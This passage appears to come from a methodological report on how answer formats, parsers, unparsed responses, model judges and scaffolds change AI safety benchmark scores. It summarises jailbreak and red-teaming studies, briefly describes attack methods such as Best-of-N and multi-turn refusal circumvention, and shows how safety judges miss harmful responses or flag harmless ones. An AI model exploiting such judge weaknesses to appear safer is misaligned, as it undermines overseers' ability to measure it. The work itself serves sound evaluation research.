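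A separate constant for each benchmark does not work either. Adding 19.6 points to every multiple-choice sycophancy score predicts open-ended scores of 76.7% for GPT-5.2 and 61.7% for Opus 4.6, but the actual scores were 60.0% and 75.0%. Adding a constant cannot change a ranking, and GPT-5.2 ranked above Opus 4.6 on multiple choice but below it on open-ended questions. This reversal also rules out any formula in which a higher multiple-choice score always gives a higher open-ended score. A constant for each model would fail too, because GPT-5.2 had the smallest gap between formats on sycophancy and the largest on BBQ.

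The correction would have to be specific to both model and benchmark. To estimate it, a tester would have to run that model on that benchmark in both formats, which would produce the open-ended score anyway.

Some of these differences could be due to chance, because each sycophancy rate comes from only 70 items with two responses each. A rough calculation that counts each item once gives a margin of error of about 16 points for the difference between two models in one format. The change of leader depends on two 15-point differences, so it would need a larger test to confirm. The 30-point difference between the gaps of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 is less likely to be due to chance, since its margin is about 22 points. Chance is an even less likely explanation for the opposite directions of the changes, because all five models scored higher on sycophancy and BBQ in the open-ended format and lower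 on MMLU.

As in the LLaMA case, constant corrections can fail even within the multiple-choice format. Berriche and colleagues tested models on one cybersecurity benchmark both by letting them write their answers and by ranking the options by their probability. Switching from written answers to ranking raised the score of Google's Gemma-4 from 45.7% to 86.6% but lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 from 85.9% to 59.2%.

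### Format and scoring changed together

The main limit of Gringras's experiment is that it scored the two formats differently. A parser extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice responses, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the open-ended ones. The gaps between formats therefore reflect both how the questions were asked and how the answers were scored, so they do not measure how much the models' behaviour changed.

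A lenient judge alone could create a gap between the two formats. If the models were as sycophantic in the open-ended format as in the multiple-choice one, 66.3% of their open-ended responses would be sycophantic, and the judge would have to pass about 30% of those by mistake to produce the reported score. On BBQ, it would have to pass more than four in five of the biased or wrong answers.

The available checks do not settle whether the judge was that lenient. A model that audited 30 open-ended BBQ responses found no lenient verdicts, but nobody ran the same audit on the sycophancy responses, where the gap was largest. A second model gave the same label for 90% of a sample, but that sample came from the paper's main study, not the format experiment. Gringras notes that having people rescore the responses without knowing the original labels would be a stronger test. Parsing failures are a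 less likely explanation, since they affected only 10 of the 2,200 multiple-choice responses.

Removing the options can also damage a question. Three of the 50 MMLU questions still referred to the missing options, and excluding those three reduced the gap in the direct runs from 8.8 points to 6.0.

A published open-ended score can differ from a multiple-choice score because the questions were asked differently or because the answers were scored differently. For an analyst deciding what to pool, the size of this gap matters more than its cause. A developer who wants to know whether the model itself behaves differently would need to separate the two causes, for instance by having the same people label responses in both formats.

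### Choosing one format as the correct one

A tester might reply that no conversion is necessary because the open-ended format is the right one. People mostly ask chatbots questions in their own words and read free text in return, so the multiple-choice score could be ignored.

Multiple-choice tests support some claims better than others. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) conclude from tests of two small models that multiple-choice scores on a hazardous-knowledge benchmark reflect what a model knows, not whether it would decline to answer in open-ended use. Testers should therefore not rely on multiple choice to measure refusal, but it is a reasonable way to measure knowledge. It also matches some of the ways companies use models, such as sorting complaints into categories or filling in forms, where the model chooses from a list.

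A plain average of the formats assumes that half of all requests come with options. Under that assumption, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 tie at 58.6% on sycophancy. If only a tenth of requests came with options, Opus 4.6 would score 71.7% and GPT-5.2 59.7%. If nine-tenths did, Opus 4.6 would score 45.4% and GPT-5.2 57.4%. A buyer choosing between them would need to know the actual share, which the deploying company could estimate from its records.

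Even with the right share, the result would be accurate only if the test items and scoring resembled real use. To check this, researchers could collect real conversations with several models and have people label sycophantic responses without knowing which model wrote them. They could then compare each format's scores with the observed rates to see which came closer, or at least ranked the models in the same order. They would need to repeat the comparison for bias and every other property, because a format that predicts one may not predict another.

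Gringras has no data of this kind and does not claim that either format measures real-world capability better. The paper cites earlier work in which multiple-choice safety scores correlated with safety in generated text, but a correlation between two tests does not show that either predicts behaviour in deployment. Open-ended use also varies. In another study by Gringras, models gave less information about a clinical case when a patient asked than when a doctor did.

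Gringras recommends that testers publish scores in both formats for every safety benchmark and calls a score in only one format "uninterpretable". That is too strong for a product that always uses one format, because the score in that format is the relevant one. For a general claim about a model, publishing both scores would let analysts pool each format separately and apply weights later, once they know how people use the model.

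## Rules that extract the answer

After a model responds, a parser has to find the answer in the text, put it into a standard form and compare it with the correct one. For the invented item about the two applicants, it must determine whether the model chose C. A person would read "(C)", "**Answer:** C" and "I'd go with option C, since the passage doesn't say" as the same answer, but a parser recognises only the patterns its programmer thought of.

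For multiple-choice questions, one of the parsers in Berriche and colleagues' audit of cybersecurity benchmarks tries four rules in order. It starts at the end of the response and looks for a line with "Answer:" and a letter from A to D, allowing for the asterisks that mark bold text. If it finds none, it looks for a line that consists of a single letter, then a line that begins with one of the four letters, and finally one of the letters standing alone anywhere. Each step catches more responses but is more likely to mistake ordinary text for an answer. As printed, the third step would extract B from a line beginning with "Because". On about 12% of the audit's multiple-choice responses, a parser of this kind gave a different verdict from the judge that produced the main scores.

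### Where parsers fail

Some models put the answer in an unexpected place. One task in CTI-Bench asks the model to rate a software vulnerability with a standard code and to write the code on the last line. Berriche and colleagues applied two parsers to the same responses. One checked only the last line, and the other took the last code anywhere in the text. The parsers disagreed on 30.4% of the responses in which at least one of them found a code. They disagreed on none of GPT-5.4's responses but on 96.5% of those from Primus-Merged, a small model adapted for cybersecurity. In one case, Primus-Merged gave the correct code and then continued with unrelated text, so the last-line parser found nothing.

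A response can also contain several possible answers. On the SECURE benchmark, Primus-Merged often explained its reasoning or repeated the list of options instead of choosing one. The parser took the first option letter, which was A whenever the model began by copying the list. The model scored 48 percentage points below its peers. Taking the last letter suits models that reason before they answer. Gringras used this rule for all multiple-choice benchmarks, and it raised Llama 4's score on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0% but made little difference to the other models. This rule can also fail, for example if a model ends by explaining why it rejected another option.

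Sometimes the parser extracts the right answer but marks it wrong, because "18", "$18" and "18.0" are different strings. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error separately from failures to find an answer. They gave 15 standard tests to 36 open models, asked the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer, and compared a parser's verdicts with those of a judge that agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time. On questions about a passage, the parser found an answer in nearly all of Gemma-3 27B's responses but still understated the model's accuracy by 28.7 points, often because the answers were wordier than the reference answers. On multiple-choice tests, it understated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points, almost entirely because of failed matches, and the model dropped nearly 18 places in the ranking.

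The opposite error is to find an answer where there is none. Gringras compared several commercial scaffolds on factual questions about AI with two options, A and B. If the parser found no answer in the usual form, it accepted any capital letter standing alone, including the pronoun "I" in a response such as "I can determine that...". Responses from the OpenAI Agents SDK averaged 765 characters, while those from CrewAI were typically a single letter, so the fault affected the two scaffolds very differently and produced a gap of 48 points between them. Restricting the parser to the letters A to E reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras attributes this remaining gap to the formatting of responses too. Even the corrected rule could mistake the word "A" at the start of a sentence for an option.

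Gringras's main experiment avoided this fault because its parser accepted only letters that were valid options for the benchmark. Repeating the analysis under many alternative choices did not reveal the problem. Gringras found it only by reading the raw responses beside their scores.

### Responses that end too early

A parser can also fail because the response ends before the model gives its answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, and changed only the maximum response length. With a limit of eight tokens, every response reached the limit and the score was 0.08%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.2% of responses reached it and the score was 93.18%.

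Cut-off responses do not always count as failures. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses were cut off, yet the score was 51.55%, so at least a tenth of all responses must have contained the correct answer before the cut-off. In another test, Verma switched on the model's reasoning mode and kept the same limit. The reasoning used all 256 tokens and left no room for an answer, but the score was still 8.4%, presumably because the parser credited numbers in the unfinished working.

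Other settings can end a response early. The harness for RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark with 30,000 questions, stopped each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while still reasoning, so its responses were empty and it scored 0.0%. When Berriche and colleagues removed the stopping rule and let the reasoning finish, the model scored 85.9%.

An extraction rule can even score an error message. The harness for SecEval requested responses of at most five tokens, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The harness stored the rejection messages as responses. Its parser found letters from A to D in them, and some happened to match the correct options, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

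### One set of responses, three parsers

Researchers can isolate the parser's effect by scoring the same responses with different rules. Verma did this with one set of Qwen3-8B's responses to GSM8K. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after "####", a marker for the final answer, gave 87.87%. A looser rule gave 54.59%. It searched for phrases such as "answer is" or a pattern with an equals sign, and took the last number if it found neither.

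The marker rule missed some responses in which the final value did not come directly after the marker, and it credited 33 fewer answers than the last-number rule. The looser rule often extracted a step in the working instead of the result. Verma does not treat any of the three rules as correct for mathematics in general. The last-number rule gave the highest score for these responses, but it could do worse for a model that tends to end by checking its arithmetic.

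RedSage-Bench offers a similar comparison across ten models. Its published code calculates three scores from the same responses, none of which is labeled the main result. Exact match requires the whole response to be the correct letter. Prefix match requires only that the response begin with that letter. The third score comes from searching the response for an answer letter.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Letter search |
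|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

*RedSage-Bench scores in per cent for seven of the ten models, from Berriche and colleagues' audit. Each row uses one fixed set of responses.*

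Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match because it often gave the correct letter and then continued in prose. GPT-5.4's two scores differed by only half a percentage point. The matching rule also affected rankings. Llama-3.3 was 50.5 points ahead of RedSage-Qwen3 under exact match but 0.2 points behind under prefix match. If one tester reported RedSage-Qwen3's exact-match score and another its prefix-match score, the average of the two scores would be 48.4%, which measures neither how often the model was right nor how often it gave a bare letter.

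A higher score does not always mean a better parser. The letter search gave GPT-OSS a score of 25.5%, about what random guessing would get on four-option questions, so the search may have been picking up stray letters.

### What to do with unparsed responses

When the parser finds no answer, the harness can count the response as a failure or leave it out. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses to a safety benchmark. The parser finds no answer in 60 of them, and 846 of the other 940 are safe. The score is 84.6% (846/1,000) if the harness counts the unparsed responses as unsafe and 90.0% (846/940) if it drops them.

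The actual rate could be anywhere from 84.6% (846 of 1,000), if all 60 unparsed responses are unsafe, to 90.6% (906 of 1,000), if all 60 are safe. The width of this range equals the share of unparsed responses, here six percentage points. Adding items to the benchmark would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but the range would narrow only if the parser failed less often.

Dropping the unparsed responses is justified only if they are safe as often as the parsed ones, which may be false. A model might respond to the item about the applicants by writing, "I won't guess from somebody's age," which is unbiased but does not name an option. Counting this response as unsafe penalises the model for a good response, while dropping it discards evidence in the model's favour. Other unparsed responses may be biased statements in an unexpected format.

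How a harness scores unparsed responses can distort comparisons because some models produce more of them than others. Suppose the parser finds no answer in only 10 of a second model's 1,000 responses, and 891 of the remaining 990 are safe. The two models tie at 90.0% if the harness drops unparsed responses, but the second model leads 89.1% to 84.6% if the harness counts them as unsafe. The second model's possible range, 89.1% to 90.1%, lies within the first model's, so the scores do not show which model is safer.

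Parsing failure rates can differ greatly between models. On mathematics, the parser in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study found no answer in more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's responses and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. Larger models usually had fewer failures, but on these tests Llama-3 70B lost 29.0 points to them, compared with 0.8 for the smaller Llama-3 8B. This means 29.0% of Llama-3 70B's responses were correct but unparsed, which is less than half of its unparsed responses. Marking them all wrong therefore understated the model's accuracy, though not by as much as marking them all right would have overstated it.

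Gringras calculated scores both ways for the three multiple-choice safety benchmarks in the scaffold experiment. Besides map-reduce, the scaffolds included ReAct, which lets a model reason and use simple tools over several rounds.

| Model and scaffold | Unparsed without scaffold | Unparsed with scaffold | Change if counted as unsafe | Change if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 0.3% | 5.7% | −14.7 | −10.7 |
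| DeepSeek V3.2, map-reduce | 3.2% | 1.1% | −23.1 | −25.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 1.0% | 3.4% | −1.6 | +0.6 |

*Change in measured safety when the scaffold is added, in percentage points, from Gringras's experiment.*

Map-reduce made unparsed responses more common for Opus 4.6, so counting them as unsafe made the scaffold look more harmful. DeepSeek had fewer unparsed responses with map-reduce, so counting them as unsafe made the scaffold look less harmful. For Gemini, ReAct appeared to either reduce or improve safety, depending on how unparsed responses were handled. Map-reduce lowered measured safety on average in all 18 versions of the main analysis, half of which dropped the unparsed responses.

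Gringras recommends reporting both an intention-to-treat figure, which counts every response, and a per-protocol figure, which drops unparsed responses. Both terms come from medical trials. A reader who also has the number of unparsed responses can calculate the full range.

A score can be badly misleading if it is reported without the number of responses in which the parser found an answer. On one CTI-Bench task, the parser found an answer in only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were correct. The benchmark's own rule excludes unparsed responses, so the model scored 100.0%. If they counted as wrong, it would score 0.2%.

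### Scoring stored responses again

Parser differences are the easiest harness differences to repair if testers keep the raw responses. An analyst can rescore every run with one parser and one rule for unparsed responses, without sending anything to the models. Berriche and colleagues distinguish this from regeneration, in which a tester changes the prompt or a setting and collects new responses. Rescoring isolates the effect of the parser exactly, and anyone with the same files and code will get the same result. Regeneration is less certain because a company can change a hosted model under the same name.

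Rescoring cannot recover an answer that the model never gave. Qwen3.6's empty responses on RedSage-Bench would score zero under any reasonable parser. In Gringras's tests of commercial scaffolds, no model chose the "unknown" option on BBQ, which looked like a large increase in bias. The stored prompts and responses showed that the software had left the options out of the prompts, so the models could not have selected it. Analysts therefore need to know why each response ended and what prompt the model received, as well as what it wrote.

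Using the same parser for every run does not make the scores accurate. Exact match, applied to every model on RedSage-Bench, would still give Primus-Merged 0.3%. Verma recommends testing a parser on hand-labelled responses, including difficult ones with intermediate numbers, units or faulty formatting. For pooling, the sample should cover every model and harness, since a parser that is right 98% of the time overall may be wrong far more often for one wordy model. If no parser works well enough, the analyst can have a judge score the stored responses.

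For some products, following the requested format is part of the task, and a lenient parser gives undeserved credit. If a company's software accepts only a single letter, for example, a model that adds a paragraph of explanation will fail there, so the exact-match score is the relevant one. But Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks aimed to measure format compliance. When a score is meant to support a claim about a model's knowledge or bias, a strict parser mixes format compliance into it. With stored responses, an analyst can report separately how often the model followed the format and how often its answer was right or safe.

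## Model judges and refusal classifiers

A parser can score a multiple-choice answer because the benchmark specifies the correct letter. When a model writes a free-form answer to a harmful request, the harness needs a model judge or refusal classifier to assess whether the answer complies. These judges can disagree widely on the same responses, so an analyst needs to know how often each one errs to convert one judge's unsafe rate into another's.

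### Keywords, trained classifiers and general models

A keyword rule, the method that takes the least compute, counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that". The rule always gives the same result on the same text, but it detects the wording of a refusal, not the harm. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 10,389 scripted conversations designed to get around refusals over several turns. In one example, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B declines to write a messaging persona that promotes a Brazilian presidential candidate, then offers a "hypothetical" persona instead. A keyword rule would probably count this as a refusal, and it would count a rambling, useless reply with no refusal phrase as compliance.

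Testers use both trained classifiers and general models as judges. A trained classifier is a language model that developers have fine-tuned on labelled examples to separate safe text from unsafe text. Meta's Llama Guard is a common choice. A general model such as GPT-4o can do the same job if the tester gives it written instructions on what counts as harmful. The tester can adapt those instructions to each benchmark, but the verdicts then depend on the instructions as well as the model.

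### From a judge's errors to the measured rate

A response is truly harmful if careful reviewers, applying the same definition of harmful compliance to every response, would label it harmful. A judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly harmful responses it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it flags. The true rate of harmful compliance, α, is the share of all responses that are truly harmful.

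In an invented test, a model gives 1,000 responses and α is 10%, so 100 responses are harmful and 900 are harmless. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.02 flags 95 of the harmful responses and 18 of the harmless ones. It reports 113 in 1,000, or 11.3%. A judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.15 flags 80 harmful responses and 135 harmless ones, and reports 21.5%. In general, correct flags make up TPR × α of all responses and false alarms make up FPR × (1 − α), so

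expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for tests with one response per request. The formula shows why false alarms matter so much for fairly safe models. In the example, harmless responses outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so most of the second judge's flags are wrong. A model that never complied with a harmful request would still score 15% with that judge.

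If m is the measured rate, rearranging the formula gives

α = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The first judge's corrected score is (0.113 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 10%. The second's is (0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), also 10%. An analyst who knew both judges' error rates could therefore correct the two scores and pool them.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the analyst assumed an FPR of 0.10 for the second judge instead of 0.15, the estimate would be 16.4%. With an assumed FPR of 0.20, it would be 2.5%. Most reports give no error rates for their judge, so the analyst cannot apply the formula to their results.

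### Error rates that change with the model

A judge may also make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each comply with half of all harmful requests, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses, but the expected measured compliance rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge misses more harmful responses from the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, a difference that its overall accuracy doesn't show.

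Chouldechova and colleagues collect several reports of differences in judges' errors. Two judges often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another study, measured success rates fell as responses got longer, possibly because the judge's errors depended on length. Judges can also favour text from their own model. Some methods of getting around refusals add strings of nonsense to the request, which may confuse the model into giving muddled answers that judges wrongly flag as harmful.

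Song and colleagues checked two judges against human labels on responses from five models. They report the share of matching labels, the false-positive rate, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Their figures fit a sample of 149 responses per model, so readers can also calculate the true-positive rates.

| Model tested | Harmful, by human label | Llama Guard TPR | Llama Guard FPR | GPT judge TPR | GPT judge FPR |
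|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 90% | 81% | 60% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94% | 81% | 56% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 91% | 2% | 26% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 76% | 18% | 89% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93% | 78% | 0% | 92% | 18% |

*Judge errors by model. The false-positive rates come from Song and colleagues; the other columns follow from their agreement figures, assuming 149 responses per model.*

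The GPT judge flagged 92% of the harmful responses from GPT-4.1 mini but only 4% of those from the small DeepSeek model. Llama Guard's false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 60%, although these extremes come from only 11 and 15 harmless responses. Applying the same correction to all five models would give badly wrong results for some of them.

Even a separate correction for each model can fail. On the full benchmark, Llama Guard flagged 83.3% of the DeepSeek model's responses. Putting its error rates for that model into the formula gives a true rate of about 109%, which is impossible. The TPR and FPR are only 21 percentage points apart, so the correction magnifies any error in the inputs almost fivefold.

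The GPT judge flagged 3% of the DeepSeek model's responses in the human-checked sample but 26.6% on the full benchmark. A change of judge could explain the gap, since the paper names GPT-4o mini as the judge in the main experiment and GPT-4.1 mini in the human check. Error rates from the check therefore cannot safely be applied to the main scores.

### Thirty points between two newer judges

Song and colleagues also rescored their benchmark with two more recent judges, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. With Qwen3Guard, the attack success rate was 73.5% for the DeepSeek model and 75.2% for Qwen3-8B. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the rates were about 30 points lower, at 43.9% and 42.9%. For the other three models, the judges' rates differed by only 4 to 10 points.

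This uneven gap changed the ranking. Qwen3-8B was the most vulnerable of the five models according to Qwen3Guard and the least vulnerable according to gpt-oss-safeguard. Human labelers judged 94% of the sampled Qwen3-8B responses harmful, which suggests that the higher figure is more accurate for that model.

Disagreement also depended on the topic. Qwen3Guard and the GPT judge agreed on 91% of the DeepSeek model's responses in the category of financial theft and other economic crimes, but on 22% in the category of unlicensed legal or governance advice. Two benchmarks with different mixes of topics would therefore need different corrections, even with the same judge and model.

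### Human labels for flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on the output of attack methods. The researchers put 100 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, to four open models, both directly and through four attack methods. StrongREJECT's judge screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful. The labellers rated each response from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful.

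By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) were harmful. The paper prints 78% beside this count, but it also describes scores of 1 as the most common and 5 as the rarest, which fits 22%. Labellers counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not work, so a demand for usable detail does not explain the low figure.

The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's own classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Moving a judge's cut-off did not help much. A judge called JailJudge got between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack, on a measure of how well scores separate harmful from harmless responses, where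 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The title's comparison with a coin flip applies to a difficult subset of responses. The test included only responses that one judge had already flagged, so it left out the plain refusals that any judge would label correctly. Accuracy over all responses would be higher. But flagged responses count as successes in an attack success rate, so errors on them directly affect the published figure.

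The researchers corrected that figure by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, the correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate among the attacks to the lowest. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the request, and each attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless responses is 64%.

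Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add back the harm the judge missed. With one response per request, the result equals TPR × α, so the two invented judges would give 9.5% and 8.0%, both below the true 10%. The researchers could not estimate the missed harm because nobody labelled the responses StrongREJECT's judge had marked as safe.

### Five findings rescored

Gringras compared a keyword rule with a model judge on one benchmark from the scaffold study. The benchmark combined 375 harmless requests, many of which look dangerous, with 125 unsafe ones, and scored whether models refused the unsafe requests and answered the harmless ones. An early version of the paper used the keyword rule, contrary to the registered plan. Gringras later scored the responses with Gemini 3 Flash, as planned, and compared the two methods on 11,622 responses. Agreement was low, with a Cohen's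 kappa of 0.35.

| Exploratory finding | Keyword rule | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in over-refusal with map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2's change on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Rate of information leaking through sub-calls | 39.3% | 4.4% |

*Four of the five findings that Gringras compared under both scoring methods.*

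Gringras concludes that the keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five findings. Only the change in over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) was much the same with both scoring methods. An apparent collapse in agreement disappeared, DeepSeek's result changed direction, and most of the apparent leakage came from the scoring. The fifth finding, that safety behaviour divides into three distinct types, needed qualifying for borderline requests.

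Gringras blames the way keyword rules handle long responses. Scaffolds make models write out more reasoning, which a keyword rule can mistake for partial compliance. The rule's error rates then differ between scaffolded and direct runs, so subtracting one score from the other does not cancel the errors.

The comparison shows that the keyword rule and the judge disagree, but it can't prove the judge right without human labels. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini gave the same label on 94.7% of 3,451 records (kappa 0.86). In a check of about 50 responses from the same benchmark, weighted towards longer ones, GPT-5.2's kappa with the original labels was only 0.49.

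### Why some rankings survive

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more reassuring result. It compared seven attack methods on four leading models and two benchmarks, scoring responses both with a yes-or-no verdict from GPT-4o and with a graded measure of harmfulness that follows StrongREJECT. For each of the eight pairs of model and benchmark, both scores ranked the methods in the same order. The levels were far apart, though. For example, the best method against DeepSeek-V4-Pro on HarmBench had a success rate of 99.7% and an average harmfulness of 0.69 out of 1.

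Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, varied how many times in a row a judge had to label an attack harmful for it to count as a success. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points but did not change the order of three attack methods. This is weaker evidence about the effect of changing judges, because the researchers called a judge repeatedly rather than replacing it. Their evaluation set also had only ten requests.

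The judge-error formula helps explain when an order should survive. If a judge has the same TPR and FPR on two models with true rates α₁ and α₂, the expected difference between their measured rates is

(TPR − FPR) × (α₁ − α₂).

The order of the models is therefore correct, apart from chance, whenever the judge's TPR is higher than its FPR. The size of the measured difference still depends on the judge. A true gap of ten points would appear as 9.3 points with the first invented judge and 6.5 with the second. An analyst pooling differences from runs with different judges would need to correct for this shrinkage, even if every run ranked the models correctly.

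Judge errors can reverse a ranking only if they differ between the items compared by enough to outweigh the true gap. This is more likely when testers compare models, because each model has its own writing style. In Song and colleagues' main single-attempt results, their benchmark had the highest success rate of the five on every model, whether Llama Guard or the GPT judge did the scoring. But the DeepSeek model ranked as the most vulnerable under Llama Guard and the least vulnerable under the GPT judge.

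The size of the gap between scores also affects whether judge error can change a ranking. On HarmBench, Qi and colleagues' attack method led the next best by 13 to 42 points, so it would probably stay first even if the judge made many errors. In the same data, two models with close scores changed order depending on the measure. The method succeeded slightly more often on GPT-5.5 than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (93.7% against 93.0%), but its average harmfulness was slightly lower on GPT-5.5. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's ranking was likewise least stable in the middle.

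Attack methods that make more attempts also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Qi and colleagues limited all seven methods to 60 queries per request, whereas Best-of-N could make thousands of attempts in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A ranking of attacks is more likely to stay the same under a new judge if the methods get similar numbers of attempts.

A stable order can still be wrong if the judges share an error, or if one of them was used to build the test. Song and colleagues used Llama Guard and GPT-4o mini to select the conversations for their benchmark. This selection favours conversations that those judges flag, which partly explains the benchmark's high success rates under them. The two newer judges are a fairer check, and under them the benchmark kept its lead on most models but not all.

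### Calibrating a judge against human labels

A tester can estimate a judge's errors by having people label a random sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include responses the judge rated safe. It must cover every model and harness, as with parsers, and must also cover every attack method.

The second invented judge flagged 215 of 1,000 responses. Suppose the tester has people label 100 of those and 100 of the other 785. On average, they would find 37 harmful responses in the flagged group and two or three in the unflagged group. Weighting each share by the size of its group gives

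0.215 × 0.37 + 0.785 × 0.025 ≈ 0.10.

This recovers the true rate without using the TPR or FPR. Labelling only the flagged responses would have given 8%.

The 200 labels give a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, which is wide for a true rate of 10%. Much of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where harmful responses are rare but each one in the sample represents almost eight in the full set. If the labellers found none, the estimate would drop to 8%, and if they found five, it would rise to about 12%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excludes this group on the grounds that labelling it is too inefficient.

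The number of labels needed also grows with each combination of model and harness. Ten models in two harnesses would need 4,000 labels at this rate. Using one set of error rates for all ten models would take fewer, but Song and colleagues' human check shows how misleading that can be. Narrower purposes can also require less labeling. A buyer choosing between two models needs calibration only for those two, and a tester can stop early if even the worst plausible error rates would not change the decision.

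Human labels need a clear rule and a quality check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used labels from its researchers for 2,370 responses and from hired labellers for the other 4,272. The hired labellers had to pass a ten-question quiz, and a review of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether responses were harmful. The labelling rule must also match the claim being tested. That study's rule counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, so a judge designed to detect usable instructions would seem inaccurate against those labels even if it worked as intended.

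### Using several judges

Several judges are cheaper than human labellers, and a majority vote can reduce errors that are independent. If three judges each had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.15, and their errors were independent, their majority vote would have a TPR of about 0.90 and an FPR of about 0.06. If all three always made the same mistakes, the vote would have the same TPR and FPR as a single judge.

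Judges share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, they agreed almost unanimously on some requests but contradicted the human labels. The paper also measured how often a judge was right on responses that all the other judges had labelled wrongly. Three judges were right on only 17% to 30% of these, compared with 51% to 59% overall. Independent judges would have done about as well on these responses as on any others.

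Calling one judge repeatedly helps even less. With the judge's temperature at 0, Monteuuis and colleagues got the same success rates from ten calls as from one. At higher temperatures, repetition can average out random variation in the verdicts but not a consistent bias. Requiring every call to agree adds another bias, since ten independent calls would all flag a response only 35% of the time if the judge flags it 90% of the time on a single call.

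When pooling results, using several judges is most useful for testing how far a conclusion depends on the scoring. An analyst with stored responses can score every run with the same two or three judges and publish a separate estimate for each. If the estimates differ, human labellers can concentrate on the responses where the judges disagree, with a smaller random sample of the rest to catch shared errors. Each added judge requires another scoring pass over every response. Commercial models can also be difficult to use as judges, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that sending them harmful requests for judgement often led to account suspensions.

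Testers can also drop the requests on which judges are least accurate. Keeping only the 41 requests with the most accurate verdicts raised the judges' average accuracy in that study from less than 60% to 70%. But dropping requests changes the sample of harms. For example, if judges are least accurate on subtle propaganda, removing those requests can make the score more reliable, but the benchmark will no longer measure whether a model will write such propaganda.

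## Scaffolds, model access and sampling settings

A harness also has to send the question to the model and get the response back. A scaffold may rewrite the question before it reaches the model, and the company hosting the model may cut the response short, supply a different version of the model or ignore a setting. Any of these can change a safety score even if the items, template and scoring stay the same.

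### What a scaffold does to a question

Gringras's main experiment compared direct calls with three scaffolds. In a direct call, the model gets the benchmark's instructions and the item, and answers once.

ReAct allowed up to five rounds of reasoning and tool use, with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt. Only 3,517 of 14,441 logged ReAct records contain a tool call, so most of these runs were a single model call with a different prompt.

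The multi-agent scaffold passes the model's first answer to a critic, which is the same model instructed to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model can then revise its answer once.

Map-reduce splits an item into pieces. The model itself writes the sub-questions and answers them in calls that do not include the original item. It then chooses an option in a final call that includes both the original item and the partial answers.

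### Average effects in 60,112 records

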